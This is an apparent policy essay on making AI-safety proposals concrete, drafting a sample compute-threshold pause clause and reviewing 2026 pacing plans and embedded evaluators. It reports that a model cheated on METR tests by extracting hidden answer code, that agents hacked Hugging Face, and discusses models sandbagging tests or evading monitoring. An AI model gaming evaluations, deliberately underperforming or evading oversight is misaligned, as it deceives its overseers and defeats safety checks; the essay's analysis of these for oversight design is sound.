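After the pause letter of March 2023, two people who followed AI governance closely argued about what was holding policy back. One thought it was a shortage of good, concrete proposals. This person expected public support to grow anyway as companies released more powerful systems, and thought the field had already gained a great deal of political will without effort and used it on a badly flawed request for a six-month pause. The same person saw no use in asking governments to make laboratories pass safety tests without describing the tests.

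The other thought both were scarce but wanted more effort to go into winning political support, which fewer people were working on. They sketched four levels of concreteness.

- At the lowest level, people have only a goal, such as not building an AI that escapes human control.
- At the next, they have some loose ideas about means, for instance testing models or monitoring computing power.
- At the third, they have chosen a policy, say licences for models above a certain size, but are still working out the threshold.
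- At the highest, they have picked the threshold and drafted the forms that companies would fill in.

According to this person, many laws and executive orders start at about the second level, and regulators work out the rest. If the American government really wanted to monitor computing power, it would find a way. Experienced officials might also be better than outsiders at turning ideas into regulations, and campaigners meet those officials by building support. On this view, "Regulate AI laboratories as we regulate airlines" would be concrete enough to campaign for.

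The best reply is that officials have to want something specific before they will assign staff to it. A minister who is merely alarmed has no reason to choose licences over liability or a new research budget, and may pick one the campaigners dislike. The comparison with regulators also holds only if a legislature has already passed a law and given an agency money and a deadline.

By the autumn of 2026, ControlAI had a finished draft of its British bill, but there wasn't the political will to pass it. AI safety was getting a good deal of attention at the United Nations, but no text was ready for adoption, and the largest powers would probably have refused one anyway. There is probably no single shortage that holds everywhere, since campaigners who already have a government's attention need a draft and those with a draft need a sponsor.

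### How the ozone treaties became specific

The ozone treaties are the defenders' best example. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments began negotiating in the early 1980s but could not agree on controls. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in most spray cans. Some of them had already done so, and the ban would mainly have cost the European Community. The Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would mainly have cost the other side because European factories had spare capacity.

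The Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on CFCs. States agreed to cooperate in research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures". But in a separate resolution on CFCs, governments asked the head of the UN Environment Programme to set up a working group on a protocol and authorised him to call a conference to adopt it, if possible in 1987. Although they had failed to agree on the substance, they had made someone responsible for continuing the work and set a target date.

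In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep loss of ozone over Antarctica every southern spring. They suspected CFCs, though other scientists had not yet confirmed the cause. In 1986 officials, researchers and companies met at informal workshops, where they could compare the costs and effects of different controls without defending their countries' official positions. Meanwhile an American environmental group had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the settlement gave the agency deadlines for deciding whether to regulate CFCs. American manufacturers now faced national limits that their foreign competitors might escape, and in September 1986 their trade group backed international limits.

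Formal negotiations started that December, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Under the original text, industrialised countries had to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20 per cent and finally by half before the end of the century. The parties also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and agreed to review the limits regularly from 1990. At the first review they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out. Countries have since phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30* from the environmental news site Earth.Org.

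Both sides can use this history. The general convention came first, and discussion helped make the limits possible. The first limits were too weak, and the parties strengthened them in much the way Karnofsky recommends. But the convention might have produced no limits without the Antarctic discovery, the lawsuit and a small number of manufacturers who expected to sell the substitutes.

Climate policy followed a similar course with a worse result. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992. At their first conference in 1995, they gave themselves two years to negotiate a protocol, and they met that deadline at Kyoto in 1997. But the United States never ratified the protocol, its targets covered only industrialised countries, and *Lessons for COP30* describes global emissions as constantly rising. Setting a deadline and appointing a group of drafters got governments a specific text but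 did not make cutting emissions any cheaper.

### Loose promises in the chemical industry

Defenders of loose commitments can also hope that companies will press each other to make those commitments specific. The American chemical industry tried this after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

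Responsible Care went far beyond a call for discussion, with ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But the codes covered companies' internal practices rather than their results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress each year, nobody outside had to check their assessments, and at the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

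In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic-release reports that American plants must file with the EPA. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

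Because the 246 chemicals differed so much in toxicity, King and Lenox weighted each one using the size of spill that a company must report to the government. The limit is one pound for very toxic substances such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release in that year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that amount. They compared yearly improvement in members and non-members, allowing for differences such as size and how well known the company was. In one version they also removed any lasting differences between individual companies or plants.

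King and Lenox found no evidence that membership had made companies improve faster, and companies with higher emissions than others in their sector were more likely to join. One explanation is that heavy polluters gain the most from membership because it makes them look like other companies. King and Lenox concluded that such self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

The study has limits. Toxic releases are only part of what the codes covered, and a company could have become better at handling accidents without its releases changing. The plants reported their own figures. Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison relied on statistical adjustment rather than random assignment. If members passed good practice on to their suppliers and customers, as two of the codes required, non-members would have improved too, and the comparison would understate the benefit.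 The industry as a whole did become cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

The programme later changed. Terry Yosie, who answered for the industry in the same article, said that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with "third-party verification". In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report which found that his research with Lenox had a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. If so, a loose commitment did become more exact, but the change took over a decade and came after outsiders had used public data to show that the first version was not working.

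### Most treaties miss their aims

Ozone is a single case, and people tend to remember successes. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) looked for every quantitative study of whether treaties work. Hoffman, who led the project over ten years, told Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and found 224 such studies among 24,096 records. The team pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

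Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended, while treaties in other fields, such as the environment and human rights, mostly did not. Of the treaty features that drafters can choose, only an enforcement mechanism had the potential to improve results, so they advise policymakers to include one.

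The defenders have some support from Hoffman and colleagues, who found that successful treaties worked by changing what governments regard as normal behaviour, not through slower legal processes. A declaration with no legal force might have some of the same influence. But the treaties they studied had more formal weight than any AI declaration so far, and most of them still failed.

The study can't settle how much vagueness matters. Researchers have evaluated only a small fraction of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, and the ones they choose may not be typical. *Lessons for COP30* wrongly describes the study as an analysis of all 250,000. Trade treaties are often more exact than human rights treaties and easier to enforce, and the parties usually make money by complying. Comparing the two fields cannot show which of these differences matters most.

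A general code can have little effect when there is neither enforcement nor much self-interest in following it. In 2010 governments adopted a voluntary World Health Organization (WHO) code on recruiting health workers from abroad, partly to stop rich countries from draining poorer ones of doctors and nurses. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports on interviews in four high-income countries, eleven months after adoption and again after four years. Both times, most interviewees knew of no significant change in their country's policies that the code had directly caused. Interviews can miss slow or indirect effects, but the answers had hardly changed after three more years.

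### When a general text leads to a specific one

In the ozone case, somebody had the job of writing the next text and a deadline for finishing it. Tobacco control shows the value of a permanent organisation. In 2003 governments adopted a WHO framework convention on tobacco, with a governing body and a secretariat. According to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, the governing body adopted a separate protocol on the illicit trade in tobacco products in 2012, and it came into force in 2018. The framework led to a more specific treaty, but the fifteen years this took would be a very long time in AI.

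Somebody who would have to pay for the specific text must also come to prefer it to the alternative. American CFC manufacturers did so when they faced national limits. The recruitment code gave hospitals short of nurses no comparable reason to do so. Similarly, Tuck School of Business says the more effective voluntary programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. These programmes also tend to have third parties check compliance and to give members a forum for negotiating new rules.

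Outsiders also need a way to measure the problem. Scientists could measure ozone over Antarctica whether or not governments wanted them to, and King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care because the law already required plants to report their releases.

The past year's calls for action on AI have few of these features. The red lines campaign set a date, the end of 2026, but no government has assigned anyone to draft the agreement. The 22 leaders who signed the call at the United Nations proposed an institution without naming a drafting body or setting a deadline. Jonas Gahr Støre hopes the Group of Seven or the G20 will take the matter up. Either group could still supply a drafting body and a deadline by appointing a working group and setting a date for its report.

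## What must a proposal state before anyone can act on it?

A working group with a deadline still needs to know what its finished text should contain. A concrete proposal on AI safety has seven elements:

- the actor, meaning the people or organisations that have to do something;
- the act itself;
- the trigger or deadline, which settles when they must do it;
- the measure and its threshold, which replace a word such as "dangerous" with a result that people can observe;
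- the checker, and what the checker may see;
- the consequence of a breach;
- the legal authority and the money to carry all this out.

Campaigners can leave most of this off a placard, but they should be able to supply it when an official asks.

### Where the list comes from

In *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment*, Tom Kalil describes meetings he held as a White House official under President Obama. Visitors told him that their subject was very important and deserved more attention from policymakers, but they didn't always have a specific answer when he asked what they wanted the administration to do. So he asked them to imagine fifteen minutes in the Oval Office with a president who was willing to telephone anyone, and to say whom the president should call and what the president should ask for. In another version of the exercise, Kalil adds that the people expected to act must plausibly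 be willing and able to do so. He points out that a company won't act directly against its shareholders' interests, which is a problem for proposals that rely on AI developers slowing down out of goodwill.

The advocate who listed the "orphaned" AI policies has a longer test of four questions: who has to act, what they must do, who decides whether they have done it, and what happens to them if they haven't.

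A proposal must state who has to act and what they have to do. In the advocate's farming example, "the meat industry" is a poor description of who must act, because every family farmer will fear that the rule covers them. "Anyone who sells more than 100 eggs a year" is much better, even if 100 is the wrong number, because farmers can reply with a number of their own. If they would accept 100,000, the two sides have a compromise, but if they would accept no number at all, they probably object to something else. The proposal should describe the required action with an active verb and an object. For example, a law can usefully tell a developer to test a model or publish a report, but not to "be safe".

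The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. It can let a risky purchase go ahead on conditions, such as requiring the business to restrict access to certain computer systems. Under section 4565 of title 50 of the U.S. Code (2018), the committee may accept such a "mitigation agreement" only if it determines that the agreement resolves the security concern. It must consider whether the terms are "reasonably calculated" to be effective, to make compliance verifiable, and to allow effective monitoring and enforcement. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the committee's staff at the Treasury, recently applied this test to the White House accord in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path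 Forward*.

| Element | The four questions | The foreign-investment statute |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who has to act? | Already settled, because the committee deals with known companies |
| Act | What must they do? | The terms of each agreement |
| Trigger or deadline | Part of the act | Part of the terms |
| Measure and threshold | Part of the actor and the act | Can somebody verify compliance? |
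| Checker | Who decides whether they have done it? | Which agency monitors, how, and how often? |
| Consequence | What happens if they haven't? | Can officials enforce the terms? |
| Authority and money | No separate question | The statute provides both |
| Likely to work | No question | Would the terms resolve the concern? |

Both tests require that somebody checks compliance and that a breach has consequences. They differ mainly in the bottom row. A law could order every large AI developer to paint its data centres green by March, send inspectors to check and fine anyone who refused. It would answer all four of the advocate's questions and could score high on all three of Abbott and colleagues' scales, but it would make nobody safer. CFIUS officials, by contrast, consider how a promise would work in the "real world" and take account of the parties' motives and incentives, according to a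 law firm's note, *Department of Justice Announces Increased Monitoring and Enforcement of National Security Agreements*.

The statute is less helpful for deciding who must act. The committee already knows which companies it is dealing with, while a campaigner who wants a rule for a whole industry has to define which companies belong to it.

### Rewriting a warning as a clause

Suppose that a campaigner starts with this sentence:

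> Developers should slow down if their models become dangerous.

If a proposal says only that developers should slow down when AI is dangerous, an outsider can't check whether they have complied. "Developers" covers both Google and a two-person start-up, almost any delay could count as slowing down, and each company may decide for itself what is dangerous. The word "should" is also a problem. Martin writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because they are unfalsifiable, and that "will" or "shall" would be better.

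The campaigner can define the actor using two figures from California's SB 53, 10^26 operations and $500 million. The other numbers in the example are illustrative.

> A company that trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million shall slow down if the model becomes dangerous.

If a proposal defines the companies it covers by revenue and training compute, an outsider could draw up a fairly good list of them. Many companies publish their revenue, and researchers can estimate training compute, although only the developer knows the exact figure. Without such a definition, companies the campaigner never meant to include would protest, while some that should comply would keep quiet and later claim they thought the rule didn't apply to them.

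A proposal must also name an action specific enough that it's clear whether a company has taken it. If a proposal only asks companies to slow down, a company could release a model in June instead of May and say that it had done so.

> The company shall stop all training of the model, and of any copy of it, for 90 days if the model becomes dangerous.

An outsider with access to the company's computing records could now tell whether training had stopped and for how long, but nobody could yet say whether it should have stopped, or by what date.

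A trigger links a company's duty to an event. If that event is a test result, the proposal must also require the company to run the test, since otherwise the company can avoid the duty by not testing.

> The company shall test the model every 30 days during training and again before release. Within 48 hours of a result showing that the model is dangerous, it shall stop all training.

An outsider who had the dates could now check whether the company had skipped a test and whether it had acted in time after a bad result, but the company still decides which results are bad.

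Before anyone can act on a proposal, it must state a particular danger and a way to measure it. The danger could be an AI system's ability to break into computer networks.

> A model is dangerous if, without human help, it takes full control of at least 10 of 50 simulated company networks, with 24 hours for each.

Two outsiders could now run the same test and count the networks, but they could still disagree about how to score it. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, found this in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer.

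METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which put the time horizon at about 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. If a clause had required a pause at, say, 50 hours, training could have continued under METR's usual scoring rule but not under either of the others. The campaigner therefore needs to add a sentence stating how such attempts are counted.

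> An attempt counts as a success even if the model exploits a fault in the test.

Under this rule, some harmless models will trigger a pause, but an evaluator can't keep a score below the threshold by dismissing the attempts as cheating.

So far, the company tests itself, and outsiders must rely on its own account of the results. The foreign-investment statute is much more detailed about monitoring. For each agreement, CFIUS must keep a plan that states who is mainly responsible for monitoring, how and how often officials will check, whether an independent organisation will do the reviews, and what officials will do if the company doesn't cooperate. In practice, CFIUS says, agencies inspect sites and hear from outside auditors. Agencies also often require the company to appoint a security officer, who must be available to meet officials without anyone else from the company.

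An outside evaluator needs enough access to be useful. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says that this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It adds that a traditional pre-release test can't establish whether models are merely getting better at evading a company's monitoring, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

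> The company shall choose and pay an outside assessor to run the tests. It shall give the assessor the model with its safeguards switched off, the model's unedited reasoning, and records of all the computing power it uses for training. The assessor shall send each result to the company and the Department of Commerce on the same day, and shall publish its conclusions within 30 days. The company may remove trade secrets from the published version but may not change or withhold the conclusions.

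The assessor could now see whether training had stopped, and the department could compare the dates of the result and the pause. The public could read whether the model had reached the threshold.

A company that ignored the clause would so far face only bad publicity. The proposal could add a fine or another consequence. The Marine Stewardship Council, for instance, refuses its label to fisheries that break its rules, and a government can withhold a grant. Under the U.S. Code, CFIUS can impose a penalty, negotiate a plan to correct the violation, require the company to submit its future deals for review for up to five years, or seek a court order.

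The consequence, whatever its form, must outweigh what a company gains by continuing. Martin argues that AI companies will slow down only if safety violations hurt them more than racing ahead does.

> For each day on which it trains the model in breach of this clause, the company shall pay $25 million.

An outsider could now work out roughly whether the fine was large enough. A company that cares only about money has a reason to comply if

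chance of detection × fine > gain from the breach.

If a day of training is worth $10 million to the company, a fine of $25 million a day will deter it only if the chance of detection is above 40 per cent. If the chance is 20 per cent, the fine has to be more than $50 million a day. Better access for the assessor can therefore deter the company as much as a larger fine, because it raises the chance of detection.

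The last element lies partly outside the clause, because a company and a department can't create legal powers or a budget by signing a contract. Kalil's questions in the Federation of American Scientists' *Increasing the “Policy Readiness” of Ideas* are useful here, including who would have to approve a policy, who would carry it out, which documents these people would need, and whether the agency has the capacity for the work. The documents may include a budget proposal or job descriptions for new staff.

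CFIUS has statutory power to negotiate and enforce agreements. In 2018 Congress also authorised $20 million a year for its work until 2023 and allowed it to charge filing fees. Even so, *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the number of mitigation agreements had roughly quadrupled in a decade, and officials said that staffing levels affected their monitoring. The report also found that the committee had no documented process of its own for deciding when to enforce an agreement, which had made it harder to respond to certain violations. MLex (2026) reported that inspections had fallen back to their historical range after a surge under President Biden. The news service did not consider this a wholesale retreat, but it asked whether companies would keep complying if inspections declined.

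> The Department of Commerce may enforce this clause in federal court under the Frontier Training Act and shall pay for its own checks from the fund the Act creates.

The Act is as imaginary as the fine. If it were real, an outsider could look up whether Congress had passed it, how much money was in the fund and how many inspectors the department had hired. The complete clause now looks like this:

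> This clause applies to any company that trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The company shall choose and pay an outside assessor, who shall test the model every 30 days during training and again before release. A model is dangerous if, without human help, it takes full control of at least 10 of 50 simulated company networks, with 24 hours for each. An attempt counts as a success even if the model exploits a fault in the test. Within 48 hours of a result showing that the model is dangerous, the company shall stop all training of the model and any copy of it for 90 days. The company shall give the assessor the model with its safeguards switched off, the model's unedited reasoning, and records of all the computing power the company uses for training. The assessor shall send each result to the company and the Department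 of Commerce on the same day, and shall publish its conclusions within 30 days. The company may remove trade secrets from the published version but may not change or withhold the conclusions. For each day on which it trains the model in breach of this clause, the company shall pay $25 million. The Department of Commerce may enforce this clause in federal court under the Frontier Training Act, and shall pay for its own checks from the fund that the Act creates.

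A chief executive and an official could sign this, and a judge could probably decide whether the company had kept to it. Lawyers would want more definitions, starting with "full control".

### What the finished clause still gets wrong

The clause is concrete, but it would fail the statute's test of effectiveness fairly quickly, because the company may resume training after 90 days even if nobody has made the model safer. The campaigner chose a fixed period because it is easy to check. A pause that lasted until the company had adequate safeguards would make more sense, but then somebody would have to define "adequate" with another measure and another threshold.

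The measure is exact but could miss the danger. A model that was poor at breaking into networks but good at helping people make biological weapons would pass every test. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, advise policymakers to ask what somebody is claiming, what the test covered, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about how well AI can reason. A company could similarly misuse the clause by advertising a score of 9 out of 50 as proof that its model was safe. The clause also would not have required a pause when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, because it counts only results on the simulated networks.

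People also change their behaviour once a number matters, so a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a police chief who, under pressure to reduce violent crime, reclassifies some of the crimes. An AI company could train its model to do badly on the kinds of network in the test while keeping it good at attacking others. It could also obey the pause but spend the 90 days training a different model from scratch, since the clause covers only the dangerous model and its copies.

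The model might also game the test. The clause covers a model that cheats to get a higher score, but not one that recognises the test and deliberately does badly. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its evaluation environment, though this is not evidence that it held back. An assessor could make it harder for a model to deliberately underperform by keeping the test networks secret and changing them often, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the assessor's scoring.

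Technical change can make compute thresholds obsolete even if everyone is honest. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* explains that OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Until then, most language models had used about 100 times as much compute in the first stage as in post-training. A legal threshold set between the two models' totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5. Epoch AI didn't expect the drop to last, so compute may still be a reasonable guide over longer periods.

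Regular review would help. U.S. law requires CFIUS to periodically review its agreements and end or amend any that the threat no longer justifies, although GAO found in 2024 that the committee had no documented process for doing so. That duty is meant to remove conditions that have become unnecessary, but an AI clause would also need a way to tighten the threshold, and a company may be reluctant to sign if someone else can tighten it later.

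The clause's worst mistake may be in its second paragraph, which lets the company choose and pay its own assessor. An assessor who finds a dangerous model makes the client lose 90 days of training and may not be hired again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied the same arrangement in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, while the true figures were typically higher.

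The researchers then tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment. The sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports such evaluations. For 233 of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent agencies repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year these auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and were far less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution.

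The campaigner could copy this by replacing the second paragraph.

> 2. The Department of Commerce shall choose an assessor at random from a public list and pay the assessor a fixed fee from a fund that all companies under this clause pay into. The assessor shall test the model every 30 days during training and again before release. A second assessor shall repeat one test in ten, which the department shall choose at random.

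The evidence from Gujarat is strong for pollution but may not fully apply to AI. The researchers changed several things at once, so the overall result does not show how much each change contributed. Inspectors can measure the same chimney again, but a model in training may have changed by the following week, so the company would have to save a copy of each version for the second assessor. There may also be very few organisations able to test a frontier model. With only three to choose from, picking an assessor at random gives less protection, and the assessors' staff may hope to work for the companies they assess.

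## How concrete were the 2026 plans to slow frontier AI?

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In 2026 the idea went from an employees' petition to an outline for legislation in about four months. Employees of AI companies published the petition, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic borrowed the phrase for a three-step plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out five elements for an American law. In June, he had instead called for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

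| Text | Who must act | What they must do | When | Who checks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June essay | Developers above set thresholds | Submit models to outside testing | Before release | A qualified third party | Government can block the model |
| July letter | US government | Support an international effort to develop tools | No date | Nobody | Nothing |
| September essay | Frontier companies, then governments | Admit evaluators, agree on limits, try to coordinate with China | At once for evaluators at Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators report incidents |
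| November essay | Frontier companies, under a new law | Assess risks, undergo tests, admit evaluators, observe a waiting period, meet safety thresholds | At several stages from training onwards | Auditors, evaluators and an agency | Government can block unsafe models |

The June proposal was more complete than the July letter or the September essay, but it dealt with a different problem.

### From testing models to slowing them

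In June, Amodei proposed regulating AI like aviation, where regulators don't let an aircraft fly until it passes technical tests. He wanted a qualified outside body to test every model above a threshold of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that presented "unacceptable risks".

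Anthropic published a framework with specific thresholds and deadlines alongside Dario Amodei's essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect. Anthropic also wanted the thresholds reviewed at least once a year, because it expected dangerous models to need less compute over time.

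Amodei did not define "unacceptable risks" in the essay, although the power to block a model depends on the phrase. He explained in a footnote that he was wary of detail because of Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework. The company had found that if it fixed a rigid list of requirements for future models, some that hardly mattered could take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. A company can rewrite its own policy when this happens, but a legislature will find it much harder to amend a statute.

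The June plan mainly covered release, so a developer could still build increasingly capable systems and use them in-house to build better ones. This worried the employees who signed the July letter. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to help develop those tools. Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording "notably careful and slightly vague".

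Others soon suggested what the tools might be. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed pacing in two parts. The government would first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would then have an incentive to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. The group was not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages, so it chose preparations that would do little harm if the danger never came.

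By September Amodei wanted to slow down straight away. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in July OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, if it were more capable, could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access.
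2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. The United States and other democracies "attempt to coordinate" with authoritarian governments.

Amodei said that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take "adequate time" to make their models safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had. Two outside evaluators with full access to a company could easily disagree about whether six weeks, for example, was adequate. The first step was much clearer, and Anthropic committed to it that day.

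### What the embedded evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic could start on the first step at once because a company can give outsiders desks, laptops and passwords under an ordinary contract, without a new law or its rivals' consent. The step also didn't require Anthropic to slow down, and the company said it would go on training and releasing frontier models while the evaluators worked, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Amodei presented embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

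The consulting firm Accenture was the first evaluator Anthropic announced. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic said that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic conceded that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

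Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they said evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition, because it and Anthropic set up a joint business group in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude models. The auditors in Gujarat also had a financial reason to please the plants they inspected.

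METR comes closer to what the researchers asked for. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it discussed using its own funds for the work at Anthropic. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, and on 15 October it announced terms for six METR employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the top tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish.

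OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

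| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Not included | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Freely with pre-approved staff only |
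| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| Right to object | METR can challenge a redaction in public | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

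In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of that. She compared them to being an employee who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved colleagues. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had picked credible organisations without being forced to, but agreed that it had not kept Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the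 promise.

OpenAI can defend itself partly because "employee-like" is vague enough to cover the access of either a receptionist or a chief scientist. Anthropic's terms are easier to check because they compare METR's access with that of a particular group of staff, so an outsider who saw both sets of permissions could list the differences.

METR's team may also be too small for the job. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". They would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Regulators can also order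 a bank to change its conduct, while METR can publish a damning report but can't make Anthropic stop a training run.

### Why rival companies can't simply agree to slow down

Companies that slow down alone lose ground to those that don't. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the laboratories might all prefer a slower race but none can risk slowing down by itself.

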